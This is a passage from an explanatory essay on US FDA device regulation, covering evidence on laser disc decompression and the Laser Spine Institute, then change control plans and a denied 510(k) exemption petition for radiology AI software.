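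Every patient in the trial was treated, so it can't show whether PLDD is better than waiting. It used a diode laser under CT guidance, whereas Trimedyne's cleared lasers were holmium models, so it tests the procedure more than any particular product. 57 patients are also too few to measure rare harms. In a Japanese series that NICE examined, 4 of 182 laser patients developed areas of dead bone next to the treated disc.

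### Reviews since the trial

American surgeons were more critical than NICE. In *Lasers in Spine Surgery*, a 2019 review in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons*, Radcliff, Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that lasers bring their own complications with no clinical benefit to offset them. They considered the available studies small, retrospective and very prone to bias.

This conflicts with the Dutch trial less than it seems to, because the review covers lasers in spine surgery generally, and a treatment can be no worse than surgery after a year and still give patients no better results. The AAOS press release, *Lack of benefits, combined with potential harm* (2019), lists the review authors' royalties, consulting work and shares involving many makers of spinal devices. Some of those companies sell products for conventional spine surgery, although that doesn't make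 the review wrong.

Newer work has not settled the matter. Kucukbingoz and Yilmaz (2026), in *The Clinical, Functional, and Radiological Outcomes of Percutaneous Laser Disc Decompression*, looked back at 96 patients whose spinal canals had narrowed because of disc problems. Their average pain score fell from 8 to 5 out of 10 over six months, but the study had no comparison group. Policicchio, Boniferro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Efficacy of Percutaneous Laser Disc Decompression (PLDD) and Conservative Therapy*, compared the laser with non-surgical treatment, but their study was also retrospective and took place at a single centre. The 2026 review *Interventional radiology management of disc herniation* covers many image-guided treatments and summarises the studies without pooling their results. The Dutch trial is still the best evidence on how PLDD compares with surgery, forty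 years after the first patient was treated.

### The Laser Spine Institute

Many people in the US heard of laser spine surgery through advertising. The best-known advertiser was the Laser Spine Institute, a chain of clinics that opened in Tampa, Florida, in 2005. In one advertisement, which ran in airline magazines, the company showed two women in bikini bottoms from behind, one with a small plaster on her back, and asked readers to guess which had just had back surgery.

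David Armstrong of Bloomberg News investigated the institute in May 2011. He drew on court filings and malpractice databases for this and related stories, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. According to Orthopedics This Week's account of his findings, the institute had sales of $109 million in 2010 and performed up to 5,000 procedures a year. It often charged $30,000 per procedure, twice what the insurer Aetna would pay for the same kind of surgery without a laser. From 2006 to 2009, its net profit was 34 cents per dollar of revenue.

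Patients had also filed 15 malpractice suits since October 2009, during which time the institute performed about 7,500 procedures. AORN's *Hulk Hogan Sues Over "Unnecessary" Spine Procedures* compares this with a national figure of about six claims per 20,000 operations at outpatient centres. The institute's rate was therefore nearly seven times the national one. The comparison is rather unfair, since the national figure includes many operations less risky than spine surgery, and a suit is only an allegation. But the institute paid at least $2.8 million to settle with seven patients, according to The Legal Examiner.

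These numbers mostly reflect a different procedure from PLDD. A doctor at the institute told Bloomberg that about 80 percent of patients had the same two-step operation. The surgeon first used the laser to burn away nerve endings in the joints between the vertebrae, then removed the bone or disc material that was pressing on a nerve, much as in ordinary decompression surgery. An expert on pain guidelines called the evidence for burning the nerve endings "pretty weak", while a Dartmouth researcher put the success rate of decompression for a narrowed spinal canal at 60 to 70 percent. So for most patients, the better-supported step was the decompression, which didn't depend on the laser.

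The institute had performed nearly 100,000 procedures, according to the Associated Press (2019), when it closed on 1 March 2019. Griffin (2019), in *Debt, lawsuits, big spending led to the death of Laser Spine Institute*, blames debt, high executive pay and a long legal fight with a former business partner, who won $260 million in damages that June. Neither the FDA nor a bad trial result forced the closure. The partner's award was far larger than the $20 million that a court ordered the institute to pay a dead patient's estate in 2018 (*The rise and fall of Laser Spine Institute*, Becker's Spine Review).

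### What clearance allowed and what it caused

The laser story counts against the 510(k) route only to the extent that a different route would have changed it. Clearance let companies sell lasers labelled for use on discs and promote them for that use. It also removed the main commercial reason to run a randomised trial, because a company that can already sell its laser has little to gain from one and a good deal to lose. The Dutch Healthcare Insurance Board eventually paid for the trial. The long wait for evidence is probably the effect most fairly blamed on the route.

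The clearance route is harder to blame for the procedure's spread. Because the FDA does not regulate surgical practice, a doctor may use a legally sold laser for something that isn't on its label. If the FDA had refused every disc indication, hospitals would still have owned lasers cleared for cutting and vaporising soft tissue. Companies could not have advertised them for discs, which would surely have slowed the spread, but enthusiastic surgeons could have kept using them on discs.

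PLDD also spread in countries where 510(k) does not apply. It began in Austria, and the studies NICE reviewed came from Italy, China, Japan and Britain as well as the US. Clearance may have helped it spread even there, because doctors took it for an endorsement. In their protocol, Brouwer and colleagues mention "FDA approval" alongside the published studies before pointing out that no randomised trial existed. The effect of this misunderstanding is hard to measure but could be considerable.

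Commercial pressures seem to explain more about the clinics than the FDA's decisions do. Van Dam notes in *Laser spine clinics use Internet search ads to push unproven, costly treatment* that drug advertisements must disclose risks, but no similar rule covers advertisements for surgical techniques. Some of the institute's surgeons also owned shares in it. The Legal Examiner cites a University of Michigan study of five common procedures at Florida surgery centres, in which doctors performed 87 percent more operations after they became investors. Ownership may not explain the whole increase, because doctors who expect to be busy may be more likely to invest. In 2015 the institute paid about $145,000 to settle allegations that it had covered hotel and travel costs to attract patients on government insurance (HHS OIG, *Laser Spine Agreed to Pay $145,000*, 2015).

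Surgeons' training was another weak point, and device clearance does little to address it. Freeman (2017), in *Disruptive Business Models*, criticised the institute for relying on its own six-month fellowship without requiring prior training in spine surgery. Freeman also doubted the institute's satisfaction figures, because patients filled in the forms on the day of surgery, after sedation or a general anaesthetic.

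The institute was selling an image of advanced technology that depended on the word "laser", so it needed a laser it could legally buy. But clearance for general surgery would have been enough, and few critics of 510(k) would want a controlled trial for every surgical laser. Not every surgeon thought lasers were the problem, either. Tony Yeung, a pioneer of minimally invasive spine surgery, told Orthopedics This Week that about two-thirds of his own patients who had refused spinal fusion got enough relief to avoid it for years. He stressed that his technique was different from the institute's.

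If the FDA had required a PMA for disc use in 1990, and a company had run something like the Dutch trial to get one, the FDA might well have approved the laser, since it was non-inferior on the main measure. Patients could still have had the procedure, but their doctors would have known some 20 years sooner about the slower recovery and the chance of a second operation. Or perhaps no company would have paid for the trial. The laser firms were selling the same machines for many other operations, and might have dropped disc use from the label and left surgeons to decide for themselves whether to use the laser on discs.

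### An enzyme that did go through randomised trials

Chymopapain, a papaya enzyme that doctors injected into herniated discs, offers a rough test of what a stricter route would have achieved. The enzyme breaks down the proteins that hold water in the centre of the disc, so the aim was much the same as with a laser. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's medical policy *Decompression of the Intervertebral Disc Using Laser* puts the two in the same group of treatments. But chymopapain is a drug, so its maker had to show that it worked before selling it.

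In the 1970s an American double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who had received the enzyme, found no clear advantage over a placebo injection, and the company withdrew its application. Later double-blind trials found that more patients improved with the enzyme, and the FDA approved it in 1982. By the time most American patients were offered the injection, doctors had good evidence that it was better than a placebo, which nobody has shown for PLDD.

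The trials were less useful for finding rare harms. Researchers already knew that the enzyme could cause severe allergic reactions. After approval, as tens of thousands of people had the injection, doctors also began to report bleeding in the brain and paralysis from spinal cord damage. Use declined, and the manufacturer eventually stopped selling the drug. *The efficacy and safety of condoliase for lumbar disc herniation* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites serious adverse events as one reason enzyme injections never became more common, and reviews a newer enzyme that may be safer.

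Trials miss such harms because they enroll too few patients. If a complication affects one patient in 3,000, a trial that treats 300 people has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one case. The Dutch laser trial, with 57 laser patients, was more likely than not to miss a complication that affects one in 100.

Little evidence directly compares laser surgery with chymopapain. NICE lists a German-language study from 1996 with 100 patients in each group, in which 68 percent had excellent results after laser surgery and 55 percent after chymopapain. The researchers did not assign patients at random. The laser group also had disc tissue removed with instruments, so the study did not test PLDD alone.

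Chymopapain's history suggests that patients would have learned much earlier from trials before sale whether the laser worked and how often it failed. Those trials would not have prevented a rush to use the laser, since chymopapain spread quickly once the FDA approved it. They also would not have revealed complications that show up only when someone tracks thousands of patients after a product goes on sale.

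## The case for keeping the route and agreeing updates in advance

The FDA and many manufacturers think the 510(k) route can work for frequently retrained AI if the company describes its planned updates in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and the FDA agrees to them when it clears the first version.

One reason to keep the route is that comparison works better for software than it did for lasers. A company can run two versions of a program on the same thousand scans and count the patients on whom they disagree, whereas a surgeon can't treat the same herniated disc with both a laser and a scalpel to see which works better. A retrained version also tends to raise the same questions as the previous one, such as how many fractures it misses, so reviewers can usually judge equivalence from performance data. If that is right, the equivalence test suits retrained models fairly well, and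 the difficulty is how often a company would have to repeat it.

### The ordinary rule for changes

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which the FDA quotes in guidance from 2017, a company must file a new 510(k) before it significantly changes a device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if it is a major change in intended use. Improvements can also qualify, and the FDA treats retraining that raises a model's accuracy as the kind of change that would generally need a new submission.

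The company first decides whether a change needs a 510(k). If it judges the change too small to need one, it records the change in its own files and goes ahead. The FDA published *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) to help companies decide. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, stressed that the standard had not changed. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that a company would need clearance for software changes that significantly alter what the device does clinically or how well it performs. A retrained model that gives different answers for some patients could easily need clearance, while a reworded menu would not.

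### How frequent retraining strains the rule

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a study of 168 devices from 2024, reports a median time of 151 days from submission to 510(k) clearance. A company that retrained its model every three months and had to file each time would finish each new version about two months before the FDA decided on the previous one, and hospitals would always be using a model at least five months old.

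The delay can harm patients. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, points out that a locked model often performs worse in situations unlike those in its training data, while the new data that could correct this goes unused. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model starts to miss strokes on its images, it will keep missing them while the update is under review, unless the hospital notices and switches the program off. Some companies would presumably save up their improvements for one large submission, or not pursue them. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, SAGES, a surgeons' society, supports such plans for the same reason, arguing that without them review could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from patients.

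Changing a device after premarket approval can produce a lot of paperwork. Manufacturers must file supplements for changes that affect safety or effectiveness, and Carvalho counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices, or about 32 each. These filings built up over decades and most have nothing to do with AI, but they suggest that even ordinary devices seldom stay the same after the FDA first reviews them.

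### What Congress allowed

The Congressional Research Service traces the PCCP to a framework the FDA proposed in 2019. Congress put it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs*). A company with a cleared plan does not need a new 510(k) for a change consistent with the plan, even if the ordinary rule would have required one.

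The FDA may clear a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate after them. The first condition stops a company from selling a poor first version by promising to improve it. The agency may also set performance requirements for the updates and require the company to notify people if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

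The FDA sets out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued as final guidance on 4 December 2024. The agency reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The 2025 version keeps the same three-part plan. Like all FDA guidance, it consists of recommendations, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

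When the FDA tests for equivalence, it treats the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics. Reviewers will mostly consider the plan after they have accepted that the device's intended use matches the predicate's. They then have to find the device equivalent with each planned change included, so the clearance covers the first version and a limited set of later ones. If the company and the FDA can't agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device cleared.

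Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles for these plans with the FDA in 2023. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, European law also exempts changes that the provider described at the first assessment, but it does not specify how detailed the description must be.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. The company says how often it expects to update the model, whether a person or the software itself will make each change, and whether every customer will get the same version or, for example, each hospital will get a separately tuned one. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but suggests that companies limit how much these can change the model.

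The second part, the modification protocol, does most of the work. For every planned change, it covers:

- where the new data will come from, how specialists will label it, and how the company will keep the test data away from the people training the model
- which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining
- how the company will test the new version, with the pass marks fixed in advance
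- how it will release the update, inform users and watch for problems afterwards

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one. If a company compared only with the most recent version, small losses could add up over many updates.

The third part is an impact assessment, where the company describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the model becomes less accurate for some groups of patients. The company also has to consider the changes together. For instance, accepting images from a new scanner and adding the patient's age as an input might each be harmless alone but cause problems in combination.

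### Which changes qualify

A plan can cover retraining that improves performance, new sources of the same kind of input (such as another brand of scanner), and a few new inputs. It can also cover better performance for a particular group of patients already within the device's indications. It cannot change the intended use. The FDA thinks a plan should generally not change the indications either, because reviewers would find it hard to judge in advance whether the device would still be safe for a new disease or new patients. Manufacturers asked for more freedom to change indications, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and the FDA partly agreed. A plan may sometimes add an indication for using the device with another named product.

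The agency shows where the boundary lies with invented examples, including these:

| Device | Change made under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable | Retraining to cut false alarms while sensitivity stays within a fixed margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Program that analyses skin lesions for a primary care provider | Running on new phones whose cameras meet a set specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
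| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Program that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and new X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |

In the ventilator example, the company makes the change it planned but still needs a new submission, because it could not define the correct answers the way the protocol required.

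### A stroke program and a new scanner

Suppose a company sells a program that checks CT scans of the brain's arteries in patients with a suspected stroke. When it detects a blocked artery, it moves the scan to the top of the specialist's queue. The FDA cleared version 1 for scanners from two manufacturers, and the program finds 90 percent of blockages on scans from those machines. The company expects some hospitals to buy scanners from a third manufacturer, whose images look slightly different, so it included retraining the model for those scanners in its update plan.

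The plan allows only scanners that take the same type of scan at the same level of detail. The company must collect scans from ten hospitals and keep those from four of them hidden from the developers for testing. Three specialists read each test scan, and the majority decides whether there is a blockage. The company must show with 95 percent confidence intervals that the new version finds at least 85 percent of blockages on the new scanner, and that the share it finds on the old ones has fallen by no more than 3 percentage points. The plan has similar limits for false alarms.

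A year after clearance, the company has enough scans, so the developers retrain the model, lock it and run the test. The model finds 364 of the test set's 400 blockages from the new scanner, or 91 percent. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 88 percent, so the model passes. With only 50 blockages in the test set, the model could have found 46 of them, or 92 percent, and still failed, because the lower end would have been about 81 percent. The company therefore has a good reason to collect plenty of scans.

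Retraining for one scanner can make a model worse on another, so the company also runs both versions on 500 blockages from the old scanners. Version 1 finds 450 and version 2 finds 447. Version 2 finds 9 that version 1 missed, but misses 12 that version 1 found. The net loss is 0.6 percentage points, and the confidence interval extends to a loss of about 2.4 points, which is within the limit of 3. False alarms are also within their limit.

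The company then adds the new scanner and the latest test results to the label, tells its customers what has changed and installs version 2. It keeps the test records and has a procedure for going back to version 1 if something goes wrong. It doesn't send a new submission to the FDA. It will have to compare version 3 with both version 1 and version 2.

Later the developers notice that the model can also be trained to detect bleeding in the brain. The company has to file a new 510(k) before selling this function, because it is not in the plan and closely resembles the collapsed-lung example. That is true even if the function works very well and uses the same scans and hospitals. A much smaller departure from the plan could also require a new submission. If one of the three specialists had left and the company had used only two, it would probably have needed one for the scanner update as well.

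### When an update fails its test

If the new version misses its pass mark, the company should record the failure and not release the update. However, Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance clarified that only an "unresolvable" failure blocks an update. If the company investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it may run the test again. A batch of corrupted image files would presumably count as such a cause.

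The exception is sensible but leaves room for abuse, since the company decides what caused the failure. If developers adjusted a model and retested it on the same scans until it passed, the pass would show very little, because one attempt could succeed by luck. The FDA anticipates a version of this problem and asks companies that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about the data.

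If a company releases a significant update outside its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

### Which version can serve as a predicate

Under Section 515C, companies can use as a predicate only the version that the FDA cleared before any updates made under a plan. A rival that cites the stroke program must compare its own product with version 1, even if every hospital now uses version 4.

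The rule limits one source of predicate creep by keeping updates that the FDA has not reviewed from becoming the starting point for other companies' devices. But it also means that if version 4 is much better than version 1, a rival's device only has to match version 1.

The bar also isn't permanent, because once the FDA clears an updated device in a later 510(k), that device can serve as a predicate. When the stroke company files for its bleeding function, it should summarise the changes it has made under the plan, and the FDA will want to understand how the current version performs. But the agency does not intend to re-examine whether those changes were adequate, so the scanner update could enter the chain of predicates without a reviewer having checked it closely.

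### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company updated its device, Fibresolve, under a plan. Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It was authorised through the De Novo route rather than the 510(k), but the FDA applies the same guidance to both. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, the program uses version 1.

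The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 44.6 percent of those with the disease and ruled it out in 88.0 percent of those without it, compared with 41.0 and 86.6 percent for version 1. The versions gave different answers for about 10 patients. The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, and version 2 was well within it, since the confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1.

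Although this is the maker's own study, it shows the method working as intended, with a fixed margin and a direct comparison on the same patients. But the margin is generous. Version 1 found 41 percent of cases, so a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it caught before. The 300 patients were also the ones studied for version 1's authorisation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either version would do on newer patients or scanners. The update was large, with a new type of model and three new inputs, so a plan can evidently cover much more than routine retraining.

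### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the letter identified plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4 percent, the first of them from the third quarter of 2023.

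Other researchers have reached different figures. The study of 2024 authorisations found plans in 28 of 168 summaries. Carvalho counted only 15 AI-enabled devices with plans up to the end of 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, covers only radiology, up to April 2026.

| Source | Period | Devices with a plan | Total examined | Share |
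|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 43 | 794 devices | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 28 | 168 devices | 16.7% |
| Carvalho | To the end of 2024 | 15 | 1,016 devices | 1.5% |
| *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* | To April 2026, radiology only | 34 | 1,080 submissions | 3.1% |

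These counts can't all be right if the researchers were counting the same thing. One count is 28 plans in 2024, and another is only 15 up to the end of that year. The preprint also reports 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone, and adding those to the 28 gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The FDA's own records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the agency's database didn't match its public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand. A team that searches the database will therefore get a different count from one that reads the summaries. Even on the highest count, five out of six AI-enabled devices had no plan.

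### Why so few companies use them

The simplest explanation is that plans are new. Companies had no final guidance until December 2024, and about two-thirds of the radiology devices with plans were cleared in the following year. Citeline's *PCCPs, International Harmonization, Nutrition Labels And More AI Updates From FDLI* reports that MiRa Jacobs, who directs digital health policy at the FDA, also described plans as at an early stage.

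The work involved probably matters too. A company has to design its future tests before it knows whether it will need them, and Ropes & Gray doubted whether this early work would get updates out faster. The firm also found it unclear how many changes a plan could include, and what kinds. To settle such questions, the FDA encourages companies to ask about their own case before they file, but Ropes & Gray warned that different companies could get inconsistent advice and that some might be put off altogether. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that manufacturers may be waiting to see whether plans save time.

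Another obstacle is that a company can't introduce a plan through a Special 510(k), the quicker submission it can sometimes use when modifying its own cleared device. Manufacturers tried to change this rule and failed. In 2024, 20 of the 159 AI-enabled devices that came through the 510(k) route used a Special 510(k), so none of those 20 submissions could have introduced a plan.

Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had got plans authorised, which counts against the idea that the process is too hard for newcomers. They concluded that there must be "unidentified barriers".

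Or perhaps many companies don't retrain very often. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on managing medical AI after it goes on sale, AI-enabled devices are still generally locked once authorised. That could be because the ordinary rule discourages updates, as supporters of plans would expect. But if companies have little wish to update anyway, the strain on the 510(k) route is smaller than both its critics and its defenders assume. We can't tell from the figures on plans which explanation is true.

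### Updates that nobody at the FDA has seen

A plan lets a company release a model that didn't exist when the FDA agreed to the plan. Reviewers can't know which patients the new model will get wrong, so letting the company find out for itself may seem reckless.

Supporters can reply that reviewers would learn little from looking at the model, because its parameters are a long list of numbers. In an ordinary 510(k), reviewers judge the model mainly by how it performed in the company's tests. Under a plan, they judge the test and decide which results would be acceptable before the company runs it. The agency no longer reads the results before release, but it expects the company to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file.

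Agreeing updates in advance makes a company commit to the data, the measure and the pass mark before it knows the results, much as researchers register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. A company that writes its submission after testing may be tempted to choose the comparison that makes its model look best. The ordinary rule is also less strict than it sounds, because companies already decide for themselves which changes are too small to report.

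This seems a good answer for narrow updates like the new scanner, where it is well known what could go wrong and how to measure it. It is less convincing for an update as large as Fibresolve's. A reviewer reading the results might notice that most of the missed cases come from one hospital, or from older women, and ask for more data. The company's staff might notice too, but they have a product to release, and the plan doesn't require them to stop unless it sets a pass mark for that group.

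The system therefore depends heavily on companies following their own procedures, and the 510(k) route gives the FDA limited power to check this beforehand. The agency must refuse a plan for a device that needs premarket approval if the company's manufacturing and quality controls break the rules, but it can generally withhold 510(k) clearance on those grounds only if the failures are substantially likely to present a serious risk to health. This is a significant gap, because the FDA regards good quality controls as essential to carrying out a plan safely.

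Outsiders can't check much either. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 percent of the plans they examined had public summaries covering all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about updates. None of the public summaries in the radiology preprint described continuous performance monitoring or how far performance would have to fall before the company retrained the model. The confidential files may well contain these details, but a hospital deciding whether to trust the next update can't see them.

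A plan guards against example uses turning into indications, as they did with lasers, because a company can't use the plan to add a new use to its label, apart from a narrow exception for use with another product. It does much less about weak initial evidence. The stroke company can show that each later version flags blockages as accurately as version 1 without anyone finding out whether patients recover better.

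## The case for exempting experienced makers from review

A PCCP covers updates to one product. The stroke company would still have to file a new 510(k) for its bleeding function, however many programs it had already brought through review. Some radiology AI companies think that the FDA learns little from these repeat reviews and that patients wait months for software that would have passed anyway. They want the FDA to exempt experienced makers and rely more on how the software performs in use.

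The law leaves room for this. The FDA may exempt a type of Class II device if it decides that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The agency's notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists the factors it generally considers:

1. The device type has no significant history of false claims or of risks from its inherent characteristics.
2. The characteristics that make it safe and effective are well established.
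3. Users can readily detect changes that affect safety or effectiveness before they cause harm, or such changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, wrong diagnosis or ineffective treatment.
4. Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class.

### The 2021 proposal

In January 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, proposed permanently exempting 84 kinds of device, including radiology AI, from the 510(k) requirement. The FDA had relaxed the requirement for these and other devices during the Covid-19 pandemic. HHS's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* estimated that preparing and submitting a 510(k) costs between $100,000 and $4 million, and argued that such costs keep new companies out of the market.

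HHS counted reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events, from November 2010 to November 2020. It found none for 34 of the 84 device types, including software that detects fractures, assesses lesions for cancer or moves urgent scans up the queue. For medical image analysers, which mark possible abnormalities on a scan, it found one report, of a malfunction. HHS concluded from the counts that the FDA no longer needed to review these devices before sale.

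Under the next administration, HHS and the FDA withdrew the proposal after three months. They said in their Federal Register notice (2021) that they found no evidence that HHS had told the FDA about the plan. Fifty of the device types had made the list only because nobody had reported a death, and one of those had 52 reports of injuries. Companies had also criticised the reliance on MAUDE in their comments, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

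According to the notice, a count of reports is weak evidence because many problems go unreported and the database does not record how often people use a device. A low count may just mean that few devices are in use. The count is also a poor measure of whether a device works. For example, a seizure monitor that gives inaccurate readings can lead a doctor to the wrong decision without anyone filing a report.

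This is a particular problem for diagnostic software. Suppose a program checks a million mammograms a year, and 5,000 of the women have cancer. The program finds 90 percent of the cancers and misses 500. A worse version finds 85 percent and misses 750. The extra 250 missed cancers look just like the expected 500, and doctors may not discover them until the tumours have grown. Even then they have little reason to blame the software, since the radiologist missed the cancer too. A laser that burns a nerve is much more likely to prompt a report. The reports in MAUDE could easily look the same for both versions of the program.

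HHS also made the wrong comparison. Almost all of the ten years came before the pandemic, when the FDA was still reviewing these devices, so a clean record over that period doesn't show that it would stay clean without review.

### What Harrison.ai asked for

Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology AI company, made a more careful attempt in October 2025. Its petition, which the consultancy Rubrum Advising filed on its behalf, covered four types of software, all of them on the 2021 list. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, says they make up about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. A maker would have needed at least one earlier clearance to qualify:

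| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks possible abnormalities | Any of the first three types |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Assesses a finding that the user has picked out | Any of the first three types |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Does both | Any of the first three types |
| Triage (CADt) | Alerts doctors to urgent scans | Triage only |

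The petition grouped the first three because the FDA's special controls for them are "largely aligned" (quoted in Carey, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*).

Harrison.ai offered new controls in return, which the American College of Radiology (2026), a professional body for radiologists, describes in its comment. A company would have to monitor its software's performance after release, make the results exportable and put the instructions inside the program. It could supply the software only to sites that train their staff on it, and the main users would have to be able to read the images without its help. The existing special controls and manufacturing standards would still apply, and a company could choose the ordinary 510(k) instead.

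In 2021 HHS wanted to lower a barrier for new companies. The petition would have removed that barrier only for companies that had already overcome it. Lunit, another radiology AI company, saw this as an advantage because it would keep unproven makers from entering the market in large numbers.

### Narrower tools for American patients

Harrison.ai's main complaint is that US patients get narrower software than patients elsewhere. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its reply to the FDA's decision, the company describes a system that looks for more than 100 findings at once, much as a radiologist does. In the US, Harrison.ai has nine clearances covering 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. It says AI helps with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Quibim, an imaging company that supported the petition, told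 the FDA that makers have to seek clearance for one finding at a time.

The cost of testing may explain much of this. Companies often have to run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the software. If 12 radiologists each read 200 X-rays both ways to test one finding, they would do 4,800 readings. Testing 100 findings in separate studies of that size would take 480,000. The petition argued that an exemption would let companies test many findings together, which is closer to how radiologists work.

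The gap in available products seems real, but Harrison.ai's reply does not compare how patients fare in different countries. Disc lasers were also in use in many countries years before anyone knew how often patients would need a second operation. The US route is open to radiology AI in general, since the FDA cleared at least 255 such devices through it in 2025. The complaint is strongest for software that covers many findings at once, because without it a lung cancer could go unnoticed on an X-ray taken for something else.

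### One clearance as proof of competence

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline to reply, which was 180 days after it received the petition. If it had missed the deadline, the exemption would have taken effect automatically. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency gave both legal and public-interest reasons.

The agency supported some exemptions. In February it had proposed its own list (Federal Register, 2026), which includes electronic stethoscopes. HHS had also wanted to exempt these in 2021, after finding two adverse-event reports in ten years. But the FDA's proposal would exempt only stethoscopes without algorithms or diagnostic outputs.

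Carey quotes the 16-page denial letter at length in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The FDA first objected that one clearance reveals little about a company's next product, because it shows that a particular device was equivalent to a particular predicate. The company may follow a different process next time, and may not even have experience with the process behind the clearance it holds (presumably because it can buy a product that another company developed).

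A company's skills may not carry over to a new disease either. For each new program, it has to understand how doctors will use it, collect scans from suitable patients and decide how to establish the correct answers. The FDA also rejected the idea that detection and diagnosis software are interchangeable. Testing whether a program finds suspicious spots cannot show whether it correctly scores a spot that a doctor has already chosen.

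The Radiological Society of North America, in its comment (RSNA, 2026), made the same point about body parts. A model trained on mammograms may do badly on lung scans because the patients, physics and image faults differ. The society added that the exemption would go well beyond small updates, because it would cover entirely new products, including ones with new kinds of model.

The petitioners' best answer is that the special controls would still require the company to do performance testing without a 510(k), and FDA inspectors could check its records. That is a fair point, but the FDA might not see a bad test until after the software was in use. Some radiologists told the American College of Radiology that the petition should at least have asked for more relevant experience. A rule that required, say, three clearances for the same part of the body would be much harder to dismiss. The FDA's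 objection is therefore stronger against the petition's low threshold than against giving any weight to a company's track record.

### Every submission put on hold

The FDA supported its argument with its own review history. It looked at all the devices it had cleared under one product code for this kind of software over several years and found that reviewers had put every submission on hold, pausing the review until the company supplied what was missing. In each case the reasons included problems with the company's performance testing or its results. Many of these companies already had an authorisation for similar software.

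If the petition's premise were right, experienced companies should have been able to get their testing right before they filed. They apparently could not.

Harrison.ai concludes the opposite, that if every company fails at first, including those that have succeeded before, the FDA's expectations may be unclear or excessive. The company's summary of the letter is also a little milder than Carey's. Harrison.ai writes that testing was the problem "in most cases", and refers to submissions filed, not devices cleared.

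Both readings fit the figure. If Carey's account is right, every one of these devices was eventually cleared, so the readings differ over what happened before clearance. Reviewers may have caught real faults that the companies then fixed, or they may have asked for months of extra analysis that confirmed what the companies had already shown. Harrison.ai suggests a third possibility, that companies quietly drop findings or narrow a product's uses to satisfy reviewers, and wants the FDA to start tracking this. The agency could help settle the argument by publishing what companies changed during each hold. Until then, the figure is a good reason not to assume that a company with one clearance is competent, but weaker evidence that each review makes patients safer.

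### Errors that a radiologist cannot see

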